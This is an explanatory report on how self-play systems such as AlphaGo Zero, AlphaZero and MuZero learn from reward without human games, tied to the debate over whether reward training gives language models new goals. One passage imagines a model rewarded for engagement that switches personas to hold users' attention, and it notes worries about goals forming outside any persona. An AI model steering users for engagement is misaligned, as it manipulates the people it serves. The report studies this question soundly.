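# What game-playing systems trained from nothing show about reward and human priors

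## Reward, imitation and the question the game systems are meant to answer

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero are game-playing programs that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published between 2017 and 2020. Between them they play Go, chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and, in MuZero's case, 57 Atari video games. All three reached superhuman strength through reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training that makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward, with no human games to copy. Their predecessor, AlphaGo, started out by imitating human games. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts at the time thought such a result was at least ten years away.

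Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also start by imitating people, on a far larger scale, and their developers then train them further with reward. People arguing about the goals of language models therefore cite board-game programs, which show what reward produces when no human data comes first.

### The terms, on a small board

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is large enough to show how these systems work. Suppose X has opened in the top left corner and O is to move, with eight squares free. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, and an untrained policy might give each of O's eight replies a probability of one in eight. With correct play from then on, O draws by taking the centre and loses with any other reply. If O takes the top middle square, for example, X takes the centre and threatens to complete a diagonal, so O has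 to block in the bottom right corner. X then takes the bottom left corner, which threatens both the left column and the other diagonal, and O can block only one of them.

The reward comes at the end of the game. It is a scalar reward, meaning a single number, here +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. It doesn't identify the top middle square as the mistake. O's forced block in the corner, a sensible move in a lost position, gets the same -1 as the blunder before it. The system can still learn from this reward because it plays many games. Over thousands of them, replying in the top middle precedes more losses than replying in the centre, and failing to block precedes even more.

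A value is the predicted final result from a given position. If O has won 20, drawn 30 and lost 50 of the last hundred games from some position, the position's value for O is about (20 - 50)/100, or -0.3. In symbols, $v(s) = \mathbb{E}[z \mid s]$, the expected result $z$ from position $s$ when a particular policy chooses the remaining moves. The value depends on that policy, so after the top middle reply, O's position is worth -1 against an opponent who knows the double threat and much more against one who moves at random.

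In self-play, a system generates games by playing against itself, with one policy moving for both X and O. Early on, both sides blunder, and X often fails to exploit O's top middle reply. Once the policy learns to make the double threat as X, that reply starts to lose for it as O, and the policy shifts probability from that reply to the centre. The learner always has an opponent of about its own strength without anyone having to supply one.

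Tree search means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. The sequence that punishes the top middle square is one branch of the tree. A computer can follow every branch on a three-by-three board, since there are at most 9!, or 362,880, orders in which to fill the squares. Go has too many branches for this. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, puts the number of legal moves in a typical Go position at about 250 and the length of a game at about 150 moves. That gives about $250^{150}$ sequences, or close to $10^{360}$. The same calculation for chess, with 35 legal moves per position and a game length of 80 moves, gives a little over $10^{123}$.

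Policy and value both reduce the search. The value lets it stop a few moves ahead and use the prediction instead of playing to the end, and the policy lets it focus on the few moves that have a decent chance of being good. In the systems discussed here, a neural network supplies both. The move prior is the probability that the network gives a move before any search. It is unrelated to a human prior, which is whatever a system has absorbed from human data before reward begins to shape it.

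### Copying players and winning games

Suppose we record a class of schoolchildren playing noughts and crosses. When X opened in a corner, the children playing O took the centre 30 times in 100, another corner 45 times and an edge 25 times. A network that learns to imitate them will settle near those proportions and stay there however long it trains, because its training ignores who won. A network that learns from reward will instead choose the centre nearly every time. If the records came from experts, who always take the centre, both networks would learn to play there. They would differ only in positions that experts never allow, where the imitator has no moves to copy.

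AlphaGo went through both kinds of training with the same network, and the two formulas are almost identical. Write $p_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives move $a$ in position $s$. The adjustments to the weights are then

$$\text{imitation: } \Delta\theta \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta} \qquad\qquad \text{reward: } \Delta\theta \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\, z$$

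A step in the direction of that derivative makes move $a$ more probable. Imitation and reward differ only in where $a$ comes from and in whether the step is multiplied by $z$. Under imitation, $a$ is the move a human expert played, and its probability always goes up. Under reward, $a$ is a move the network itself played, and its probability goes up if $z$ is +1 and down if $z$ is -1.

Silver and colleagues first trained a network to predict experts' moves, using 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. It predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time in positions it had not seen before. They then copied its weights into a second network and trained the copy with reward. This is a human start, meaning RL that begins from a network trained to imitate people. The reward-trained network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network, but the imitation network gave AlphaGo's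 search better move priors. The researchers presumed that this was because people pick a varied set of promising moves, whereas reward pushes a policy towards the single best one. The reward-trained network was the better basis for predicting who would win from a position.

AlphaGo Zero provided a cleaner comparison. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a network by self-play from random weights, with no human examples. The papers call this "tabula rasa" (blank-slate) learning. They also trained a network of the same architecture to predict the expert moves in the KGS records. This second network was better at predicting both human moves and the winners of professional games, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Playing like strong players is evidently different from playing well, and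 training can improve one while making the other somewhat worse.

### Reward on top of human text

A language model is a policy too. Its position is the text so far, and its move is the next word or piece of a word. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict how a huge body of mostly human text continues, which is imitation in the sense above. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, stresses how much good prediction requires. To continue a story in which a woman asks a former colleague for a reference, unaware that he is after the same job, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and believes. The essay calls the characters that a model learns to simulate personas. After pretraining, developers set the model up to write the assistant's part in a dialogue with a user, and train it to write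 that part the way they want. A common method is RL from human feedback, which *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* explains. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and RL then moves the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. For some tasks an automatic check can supply the score instead, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

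So the order is the same as AlphaGo's, with imitation first and then reward. The dispute is over whether reward, when applied to a model that already imitates people, creates new goals or changes the weight of dispositions the model already has. A goal here means an outcome that the system's own computation steers towards, which is distinct from the reward used in training. For example, a printed table with the right reply to every noughts-and-crosses position would earn the highest reward available without having winning as a goal.

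Suppose that a pretrained model, asked for a piece of code, in effect assigns a probability of 0.2 to the author being a careful programmer and 0.8 to the author being a careless one. The careful programmer would write a particular tidy solution half the time, and the careless one a tenth of the time. If training on that solution works like evidence about who is writing, Bayes' rule raises the careful programmer's probability from 20% to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.08), or about 56%. Training has changed only the weights on the two characters, while the characters and their aims remain the same. Marks and colleagues describe a strict version of this view, in which all fine-tuning is such updating, and judge it somewhat too strong for the evidence. They are more sympathetic to a looser version, in which training also alters the assistant's character but still uses the machinery for simulating people that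 the model developed in pretraining.

On the opposing view, enough reward builds a different kind of machinery, which pursues outcomes that no character in the text wanted and produces the friendly assistant only because doing so earns reward. The popular picture is of a shoggoth, a tentacled alien from horror fiction, holding up a human mask.

Some cases fit neither description well. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer who rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to switch to whichever persona holds the user's attention. Each persona would come from the training text and none would aim for engagement, but the system as a whole would steer towards it. Changing the weight given to each persona, afresh in every conversation, then amounts to something very like a new goal. The question therefore has to be asked about the whole system as well as the character it plays.

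If the assistant's character accounts for everything the system does, people can predict the system roughly as they predict one another, and can make it safe by giving that character safe intentions. If the system has a separate source of goals, they could study the character thoroughly and still be surprised. Marks and colleagues had the impression, which they did not measure, that their account did not become worse at predicting behaviour over 2025, a year in which training after pretraining grew substantially. They also expect that scaling up such training massively would give goals from outside any persona an opportunity to form. A commenter on the forum version of *The persona selection model* pressed this point, citing the scenario *AI 2027*, in which RL begins to have a significant effect as it comes to use more computing power than pretraining.

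Marks and colleagues themselves cite AlphaZero as proof that RL can build goal-directed behaviour in a network that starts from random weights. The network had not learned from human data, so RL could not have produced this behaviour by strengthening a human character already in it. Game systems like this are the extreme case of reward with no imitation before it, and the disagreement is over how close a language model could come to that extreme.

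### The systems in order

Each system in the series did without something that earlier programs had relied on.

- **AlphaGo (2016)** dropped the handcrafted formula for judging positions that chess programs such as Deep Blue used, but it learned from human games before it learned from reward.
- **AlphaGo Zero (2017)** dropped the human games, and with them, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero*, the hand-engineered board features and the fast random playouts that had helped AlphaGo to judge positions.
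- **AlphaZero (preprint 2017, paper 2018)** dropped what was peculiar to Go: Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, no longer exploited the symmetry of the Go board, and used nearly the same settings for all three games.
- **MuZero (preprint 2019, paper 2020)** dropped the rules as the basis for looking ahead: the system of Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, searches with a model of the game that it has learned from play.

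## What "blank slate" means and what these systems were still given

In this report, training is blank-slate if the network starts from random weights and uses no records of human play, so it can't learn by copying human moves or predicting who won human games. Programmers can still write some of their own knowledge of the game into the program.

People who argue over whether AlphaGo Zero was a blank slate often mean different things by the term. It can mean that the program learned without human examples, which is the definition just given; that nobody's understanding of the game shaped its design; or that it began with no assumptions about how to generalise from one position to another.

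The chess program Meep, which Silver and colleagues describe in the AlphaZero paper, learned without human examples, but its developers chose by hand which features of a position it should measure. They set the initial weights on those features at random and trained them by self-play. Meep won 13 of 15 games against international masters.

No learner can do without built-in assumptions. Suppose a program learning noughts and crosses has found that O loses by replying in the top middle when X opens in the top left corner. It has never tried replying in the left middle, which is the same move reflected in the diagonal. Its past games don't settle what it should predict there. If it treats the board as symmetrical, it will predict a loss. If it uses a lookup table with a separate entry for every position, the entry for this one will still hold its starting value, which amounts to assuming that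 one position is no guide to another.

### The list in the AlphaGo Zero paper

Silver and colleagues list four pieces of domain knowledge in AlphaGo Zero. They define domain knowledge as whatever someone would have to replace before the system could learn a different game of the same general kind.

1. The rules of Go. The search uses them to work out the position after each sequence of moves it considers, and to score any sequence that reaches the end of the game. They also supply the legal moves. A game stops when both players pass, or after 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board.
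2. The scoring method. Human scoring assumes that players stop once the borders of their territories are settled, and a program that starts with random moves can't be relied on to do that. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives a result for any final position. Its evaluation games used the ordinary Chinese rules.
3. The shape of the input. The network receives the position as a 19-by-19 image, so its structure matches the grid of the board from the start.
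4. Symmetry. Rotating or reflecting a Go position makes no difference to the game, so each position has eight equivalent versions. Training used all of them, and the search showed the network one at random. Swapping the colours makes no difference either, apart from the points that White receives for moving second, so the network always sees the board from the side of the player to move.

Symmetry saves a good deal of learning. In noughts and crosses it reduces nine opening moves to three: corner, edge and centre.

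The researchers built AlphaGo Zero without a rule that all previous Go programs had, which forbade a player to fill in its own eyes. Eyes are the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. Filling them is usually a blunder, and AlphaGo Zero had to learn to avoid it.

The four items exclude the search settings because these are not facts about Go, but the researchers did tune them on Go. The settings include constants that control, for instance, how strongly the search favours moves it has seldom tried. The team used an automatic optimiser to find the constants with which a network from a preliminary training run played best. Before the final 40-day run, they tuned the constants again using the network from the earlier three-day run. Each run went ahead without human intervention, but the last one benefited from what the team had learned in the others. That information came from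 the program's own games, not from human ones.

### What AlphaZero and MuZero gave up

Without the symmetries, AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 games of Go against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. This shows that a system can reach this strength without symmetry, but not that symmetry was useless, because AlphaZero had trained on 21 million games of Go and the older program on only 4.9 million. Silver and colleagues kept the search constants from Go for chess and shogi, but scaled the random noise that makes the search try unlikely moves to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

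AlphaZero was given more information about the rules than AlphaGo Zero, because chess has more rules than Go. Its chess input records whether castling is still legal, how often the position has occurred, and how many moves have passed without a capture or pawn move. Its output covers 4,672 conceivable moves, arranged by a piece's starting square and how it moves from there. This human-designed arrangement evidently helped mainly with training speed, since training with a plain list of moves was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical.

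Schrittwieser and colleagues identify three places where AlphaZero's search relied on the rules: finding the position that follows a move, excluding illegal moves, and recognising the end of the game. MuZero's learned model does all three, though imperfectly. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) shows branches of a Gomoku search in which MuZero puts stones on occupied points or carries on after somebody has won by getting five stones in a row.

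MuZero still receives the legal moves in the current position of the real game, though not in the positions it imagines, and it receives the result at the end. It also kept AlphaZero's tree search and type of network. Its input also reflects knowledge of chess. AlphaZero's network received the last eight positions of a game, and the MuZero team raised this to 100 for chess so that the network could predict draws correctly. A chess game can be drawn after 50 moves without progress, and eight positions are too few to show when that is about to happen. The claim that MuZero plays "without any knowledge of the game rules" is therefore right about its lookahead but too strong about its design.

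### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist then at New York University, thought that DeepMind had overstated its case well before MuZero appeared. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes the abilities of any person or machine as

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

where $a$ stands for built-in algorithms, $r$ for built-in ways of representing things, $k$ for built-in knowledge and $e$ for experience. A true blank slate would have $r$ and $k$ at zero and $a$ close to it, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights in response to reward. AlphaGo Zero was nowhere near this. Its programmers wrote the tree search themselves, and the system did not learn it from playing. They also chose a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere on the board, so that a shape learned in one corner is recognisable in another.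 Marcus adds the rules, the board and the symmetries, and points out that the team included Fan Hui, a former European Go champion.

Marcus then argues that this structure explains part of the success. DeepMind's earlier program for Atari games worked from the pixels, the score and the joystick moves, without built-in rules, symmetries or tree search. He supposes that this program, which was much closer to a blank slate, would have failed at Go. If so, AlphaGo Zero's success is evidence for building in the right structure.

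He had no experiment with the Atari program to cite, but the AlphaGo Zero paper supports his point about tree search. It reports an Elo rating of 5,185 for the full program and 3,055 for its network alone, which chose the most probable move without looking ahead. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. The network's rating was slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui in 2015.

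The case for the other built-in parts is weaker. AlphaZero dropped the symmetry trick even in Go, whereas Marcus treats its absence from the chess program as a choice people made because they knew chess. Convolution suits Go, where the rules are the same all over the board, better than chess, where a queen can cross the board in one move and pawns move differently on different ranks. AlphaZero nevertheless used the same kind of network for chess and played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, without losing. MuZero handled both Atari and board games with the rules taken out of its search, although Marcus had expected a single system for both to need more built-in machinery than a system for either one. It did keep the tree search, which he considered the most important built-in part.

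Later systems show that even tree search is unnecessary in some difficult games. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for an online strategy game in which each player sees only part of the map. The agent uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with no tree search or convolutional network. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained an agent called Ataraxos for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. They trained it without search and added search only when it played. In a shorter variant of the game, the network alone won 50-game matches against three of the four top-ranked players. These results don't cover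 Go, so Marcus may still be right that Go needs lookahead.

Marcus's objection refutes the title *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* if "knowledge" includes what programmers know. It also refutes "no human design" and "no built-in assumptions", though he accepts that no learner could meet the second description. He cites a theorem showing that every learning algorithm generalises in some particular way and none is best for all problems. His objection does not affect "no human examples", and he agrees in a footnote that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero do not need libraries of human games.

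Built-in structure also does not make a system resemble people. Marcus himself doubts that humans are born with anything like AlphaGo Zero's tree search. Convolution may even have made the program less like human players. People who take up Go learn early about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training, plausibly because each of its pattern detectors covers a small area.

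### Hard cases

A useful definition should also cover systems that combine learning from reward with other kinds of human help. AlphaGo Master, an unpublished program that beat leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but began by imitating human games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game between teams of five heroes.

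| System | Human examples | Human design | Blank-slate training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, which it first learned to imitate | Handcrafted board features and fast playouts | No |
| OpenAI Five | Purchase records, used to vary the heroes' items | Detailed rewards, scripted purchases | Yes, with one small exception |
| Ataraxos | None | Inputs that record threats, evasions and protection | Yes |
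| Generals.io agent | None | Starting positions that grow harder | Yes |

AlphaGo Master shows that blank-slate training is a fact about a system's history. Its algorithm would have qualified, and its starting weights did not.

OpenAI Five is the hardest to classify. Berner and colleagues rewarded not only winning but also things that players generally agree are good, such as gaining gold and destroying towers, and they penalised a hero for each second in the wrong part of the map. Team members drew up this list at the start from their own knowledge of the game. A fixed script bought each hero's items, though the researchers varied it at random during training, partly with items that the same hero usually buys in human games. Those item choices were the only human game data in the system. Because the script made the purchases, the network never learned to copy them and only had to play with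 the items it received.

Human opinion about good play influenced OpenAI Five almost entirely through the reward. The researchers ran a small experiment in which the reward depended only on winning or losing. That agent learned far more slowly but reached a skill rating of 155. For comparison, a hand-coded program scores about 100, and the version that beat the champions scored 254. The detailed reward was therefore not necessary for competent play. Nobody knows whether an agent could have reached champion level without it, because nobody ran the experiment at full scale.

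Ataraxos has a simple reward but elaborate inputs. The inputs record which pieces have threatened others, moved out of danger or moved to protect a neighbour. Stratego's official rule against endless chasing already refers to threats and evasions, but protection is a tactical idea the designers added. Training also penalised the network for departing from a fixed policy. That policy chose a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it, so the penalty did not tie the network to human play, as it could have if the policy had imitated people.

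The Generals.io agent needed a different kind of help, which was to start with easier games. A player wins by capturing the opponent's base, which is at least 17 steps away in a normal game, and a network playing at random almost never gets there. So Straka and colleagues began with bases two to six steps apart and widened the gap each time the agent could reliably beat a random opponent. The agent still had to work out how to win at each stage.

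In the dispute about goals, the relevant sense of "blank slate" is having no human behaviour to copy. AlphaGo Zero's grid, symmetries and search procedure gave it no human character traits for reward to strengthen. OpenAI Five's reward expressed its designers' views about good play. But if the system learned to pursue gold or towers, it learned this from the reward, not by imitating people who wanted them.

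## How one result per game becomes superhuman play

Each game of Go that AlphaGo Zero plays against itself lasts about 150 moves and produces a single number, +1 or -1. That number trains only the network's value estimate, which predicts who will win. The policy, which suggests moves, learns from the program's own tree search, whereas AlphaGo's reward learning raised the probability of every move the winner made, including blunders. The search starts from the network's first guess at a move and usually finds a better one. The network then learns to make the better guess straight away, and the next search starts from that improved guess.

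### One search by hand

The network takes a position $s$ and returns $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ holds the move priors, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The value $v$ is a number between -1 and +1 for the player to move. The input consists of 17 grids of ones and zeros. Eight mark the player's own stones over the last eight turns, eight mark the opponent's, and the last gives the colour to move.

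A search is a series of simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows the tree as far as it goes, always taking the move with the highest $Q + U$. On reaching a position that isn't yet in the tree, it adds the position, runs the network on it once and sends $v$ back up the path. $N(s,a)$ counts how many simulations have gone through move $a$ from position $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average of the values they brought back, or 0 for a move with no visits. Silver and colleagues define the other part as

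$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $P(s,a)$ is the move prior, the sum counts the visits to all moves from $s$, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant. $Q$ favours moves that have turned out well. $U$ favours moves that the network likes and the search has neglected: it falls when a move gets a visit and creeps up while other moves get theirs.

Take noughts and crosses again, with X in the top left corner and O to reply. Suppose a half-trained network gives priors to only three replies: 0.5 to the top middle, 0.3 to the centre and 0.2 to the bottom right corner. Only the centre avoids a forced loss, so the highest prior is on a losing move. With $c_{\text{puct}} = 1$ and all values given from O's side, the table shows $Q + U$ for each reply before each simulation, then the reply that the simulation takes and the value it returns.

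| Simulation | Top middle | Centre | Corner | Reply taken | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Top middle | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Top middle | -0.5 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.28 | Centre | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.35 | Centre | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Corner | -0.4 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.32 | -0.18 | Centre | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.28 | -0.16 | Centre | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.26 | -0.14 | Centre | 0.1 |

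Before the first simulation there are no visits, so $U$ is zero everywhere and we let the highest prior break the tie. The network rates the position after the top middle reply at 0.1, which is a mistake. The second simulation follows the same reply, then X's move in the centre. The network rates that position at -0.5, so $Q$ for the top middle becomes the average of 0.1 and -0.5, or -0.2. Before the third simulation, the top middle scores $-0.2 + 0.5 \times \sqrt{2}/3$, or 0.04, while the untried centre scores $0.3 \times \sqrt{2}$, or 0.42.

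After eight simulations, the top middle has two visits, the centre five and the corner one. Their shares of the visits are 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125, compared with priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A ninth simulation would visit the top middle again, because its score has risen to 0.27 and the centre's has fallen to 0.24.

The search corrected the network using only the network's own evaluations and the rules. This worked because the network evaluated the position after X's reply more accurately than the one before it. Later positions are usually easier to evaluate because less of the game remains to be worked out, and at the end the rules determine the result exactly.

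### From the search to the training targets

The visit counts become the policy target, $\pi(a \mid s) = N(s,a)^{1/\tau} / \sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}$. At temperature $\tau = 1$, the target equals each move's share of the visits, and as $\tau$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most visited move. AlphaGo Zero samples from the visit shares for the first 30 moves of a game, so that its games vary, and then plays the most visited move. The priors at the root of the tree are one quarter random noise, which makes the search try unlikely moves.

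When the game ends, the program stores $(s, \boldsymbol{\pi}, z)$ for each position, where $z$ is the result from the side of the player to move. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the value to predict the winner. The second is smallest when the priors equal the search's visit shares. The third discourages large weights, which helps stop the network from memorising its training games.

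In the example, the second term is 1.13 and would fall to 0.90 if the priors matched the visit shares. The network produces its priors by giving each move a raw score and converting the scores to probabilities. Training on the second term changes each raw score in proportion to $\pi - p$, which is −0.25 for the top middle, +0.325 for the centre and −0.075 for the corner. One position therefore corrects the scores of all three moves, and the correction does not depend on who goes on to win.

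In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently arrived at the same loop and tested its parts on Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. They trained one network to predict the single move a search chose and another to match the search's visit shares. The two networks mispredicted the chosen move about equally often (47.0% and 47.7% of the time), but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit shares show when two moves are nearly as good as each other, so a network trained on them can be most accurate in positions where the choice matters. After more training, the second network played without any lookahead and won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, which ran 10,000 simulations a move.

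The network also improves the search, which is the other half of the loop. Guided by the network's priors, the search won 97% of its games against the same search without them. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search raised its win rate only to 56%.

According to *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020), visit shares should be better than the priors that went into them because they approximate the policy with the highest average $Q$ after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the priors. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) adds that this ideal policy gives every move the same $Q + U$, which a search roughly achieves by repeatedly visiting the move with the highest score. With few simulations the approximation is poor, and the 2020 paper recommends training on the ideal policy instead.

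The penalty keeps each step small by discouraging departures from the network's current priors. Training then moves those priors towards the new target, and the next search starts from the updated priors, so a long series of small steps can end far from where it began.

Search does not guarantee an improvement. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, describes how it can fail. If the program always resigns lost games early, its training data contain few finished games. Its value estimates may then become unreliable near the end of the game, and because every $Q$ is an average of such estimates, the search can turn a good prior into a bad target. AlphaGo Zero resigns clearly lost games, but it plays one game in ten to the end regardless. Silver and colleagues used those games to keep mistaken resignations below 5%, and the games also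 provide real endings to learn from.

As a further safeguard, AlphaGo Zero tested each new network before using it to generate training games. The best network so far played 25,000 games at a time, and training drew positions from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the current best and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. Silver and colleagues dropped this test in AlphaZero, which always generated games with its latest network and still learned successfully.

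### The two training runs

The first full run of AlphaGo Zero lasted three days. The program played 4.9 million games against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none under the time controls of the Seoul match, using 4 of Google's specialised AI chips while its opponent used 48.

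The second run started again from random weights, with a network about twice as deep. Over 40 days it produced 29 million games and trained on 3.1 million batches, each the same size as before. The resulting program has an Elo rating of 5,185, and its network without search reaches 3,055. If the Elo formula holds over a gap this wide, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games.

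The network alone has nevertheless learned much of what search finds. It plays almost as well as the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, which ran a tree search on 176 graphics processors. The remaining gap between the network alone and the network with search is useful in training, because a network that already matched its own search would have nothing left to learn from it. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that this kind of gap persisted throughout MuZero's training in Go. It was much smaller in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, as expected in a game where precise lookahead matters less.

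### Counting the bits

A win or a loss carries at most one bit of information, and less if one side is the favourite. The results of the three-day run therefore carried at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.6 megabytes.

We can compare this with the size of the network by adding up its layers. The first layer applies 256 filters, each covering a 3-by-3 patch of all 17 input grids, which takes $3 \times 3 \times 17 \times 256 = 39{,}168$ weights. Then come 19 blocks of two layers each. Every layer in a block has 256 filters over the 256 outputs of the layer before, so a block has

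$$2 \times (3 \times 3 \times 256 \times 256) = 1{,}179{,}648$$

weights, and the 19 blocks have about 22.4 million. The parts that compute the priors and the value add some 355,000, and smaller adjustments add about 20,000. The total is about 22.8 million parameters, or nearly five for each bit in the results. The network in the 40-day run had 39 blocks and about 46.4 million parameters, against at most 29 million bits.

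The search supplies far more information than the game results. At 150 moves a game, the three-day run produced about 735 million positions, each with a target over 362 moves. Picking out one move from 362 takes $\log_2 362$, or about 8.5 bits, so the targets could carry about 6 billion bits even if each only identified the best move. That overstates the new information, because much of a target repeats what the network already predicts. In the noughts-and-crosses search, the target differed from the priors by about a third of a bit. At that rate, the run would still have given the policy about 240 million bits, nearly fifty times as many as the results.

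Experience with later programs confirms that results are the scarce part of the data. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a Go program that learns by the same method and starts from random play. Wu observes that the value is trained on one noisy win-or-loss result per game, so it would learn better from many quick games. The policy needs long searches, since a short one hardly departs from the priors. KataGo therefore searched deeply on a quarter of its turns, trained only on those, and searched only briefly on the rest to finish more games.

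Wu also had the network predict the final score and which player would own each point of the board. If a player loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership of that corner shows what went wrong, which the loss alone does not. Without these extra targets, training took about 1.65 times as long. The targets follow from the rules of Go and the finished board, so KataGo learned much more from each game without any human examples. Its main run used 4.2 million games. With all the improvements together, it surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of the AlphaZero method, using about a fiftieth of the computation.

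### Why the count misleads

All these bits came from inside the program, since AlphaGo Zero chose the moves for both sides and the rules decided who won. The code, starting weights and random seeds determine every game in the run, except for the effects of timing differences between chips, which matter no more than a different seed would. Strictly speaking, then, the 29 million games contain hardly more information than the program that generated them. By the same measure, a table of the first billion prime numbers contains almost no information, because a few lines of code can print it.

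Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use AlphaZero to show what is wrong with this accounting. Write $K(x)$ for the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. For any computation $f$,

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

with $c$ a constant, so running a short program on a short input can never create much information. The theory behind this inequality puts no limit on computing time. With unlimited time, a learner could work out perfect play from the rules of Go by following every branch, and no game would teach it anything. For a learner that can't do this, the outcome of a long search is news, even though the rules already implied it.

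Epiplexity is an alternative measure of the amount of structure that a learner with limited time can extract from data. Among all programs that run within the time limit, one gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and the extra bits it needs to specify the data. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity. The extra bits look random to such a learner.

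They tested the idea with rows of 64 cells, each on or off, that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Language models had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the models soon learned all there was to learn, under rule 30 they made no progress, and under rule 54 they kept improving as they trained with more computation. All three rules take eight bits to write down and the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 produced a lot of learnable structure. The strength of AlphaGo Zero shows that self-play in Go also produces a lot of it, but other tasks with a clear rule for success may not.

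AlphaGo Zero therefore needed a lot of computation, and most of it went into search. AlphaZero used 5,000 chips to generate games and 64 chips of a newer type to train the network. For each board game, MuZero used 1,000 chips to generate games and 16 for training. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel puts AlphaGo Zero's computation at $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, far more than any other AI system of its time had used.

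AlphaGo Zero's network started with random weights and became superhuman on fewer bits of game results than it had parameters. This undermines the argument that one bit per game is too little to build anything new, so reward can only adjust what a network already contains. The reward is only a scoring rule that fits in a few lines of code, but the search ranks moves by their predicted results, so every one of those hundreds of millions of targets depends on the rule. If the rule had rewarded losing, the same system would have become expert at losing.

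### MuZero's learned game

MuZero runs the same loop without the rules inside its search. Schrittwieser and colleagues give it three functions, which they train together:

- $s^0 = h_\theta(o_1, \ldots, o_t)$ turns the observations so far, such as board positions or screen images, into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers.
- $r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k)$ takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
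- $\mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$ gives the move priors and the value for a hidden state.

MuZero's search works in much the same way as AlphaZero's, except that it applies $g$ and evaluates the new hidden state instead of placing a stone on the board and evaluating the new position.

To train the three functions, the program picks a position from a recorded game and feeds in the next five moves that it actually played. At each step it compares its predictions with the record:

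$$l_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \left[ l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k) \right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

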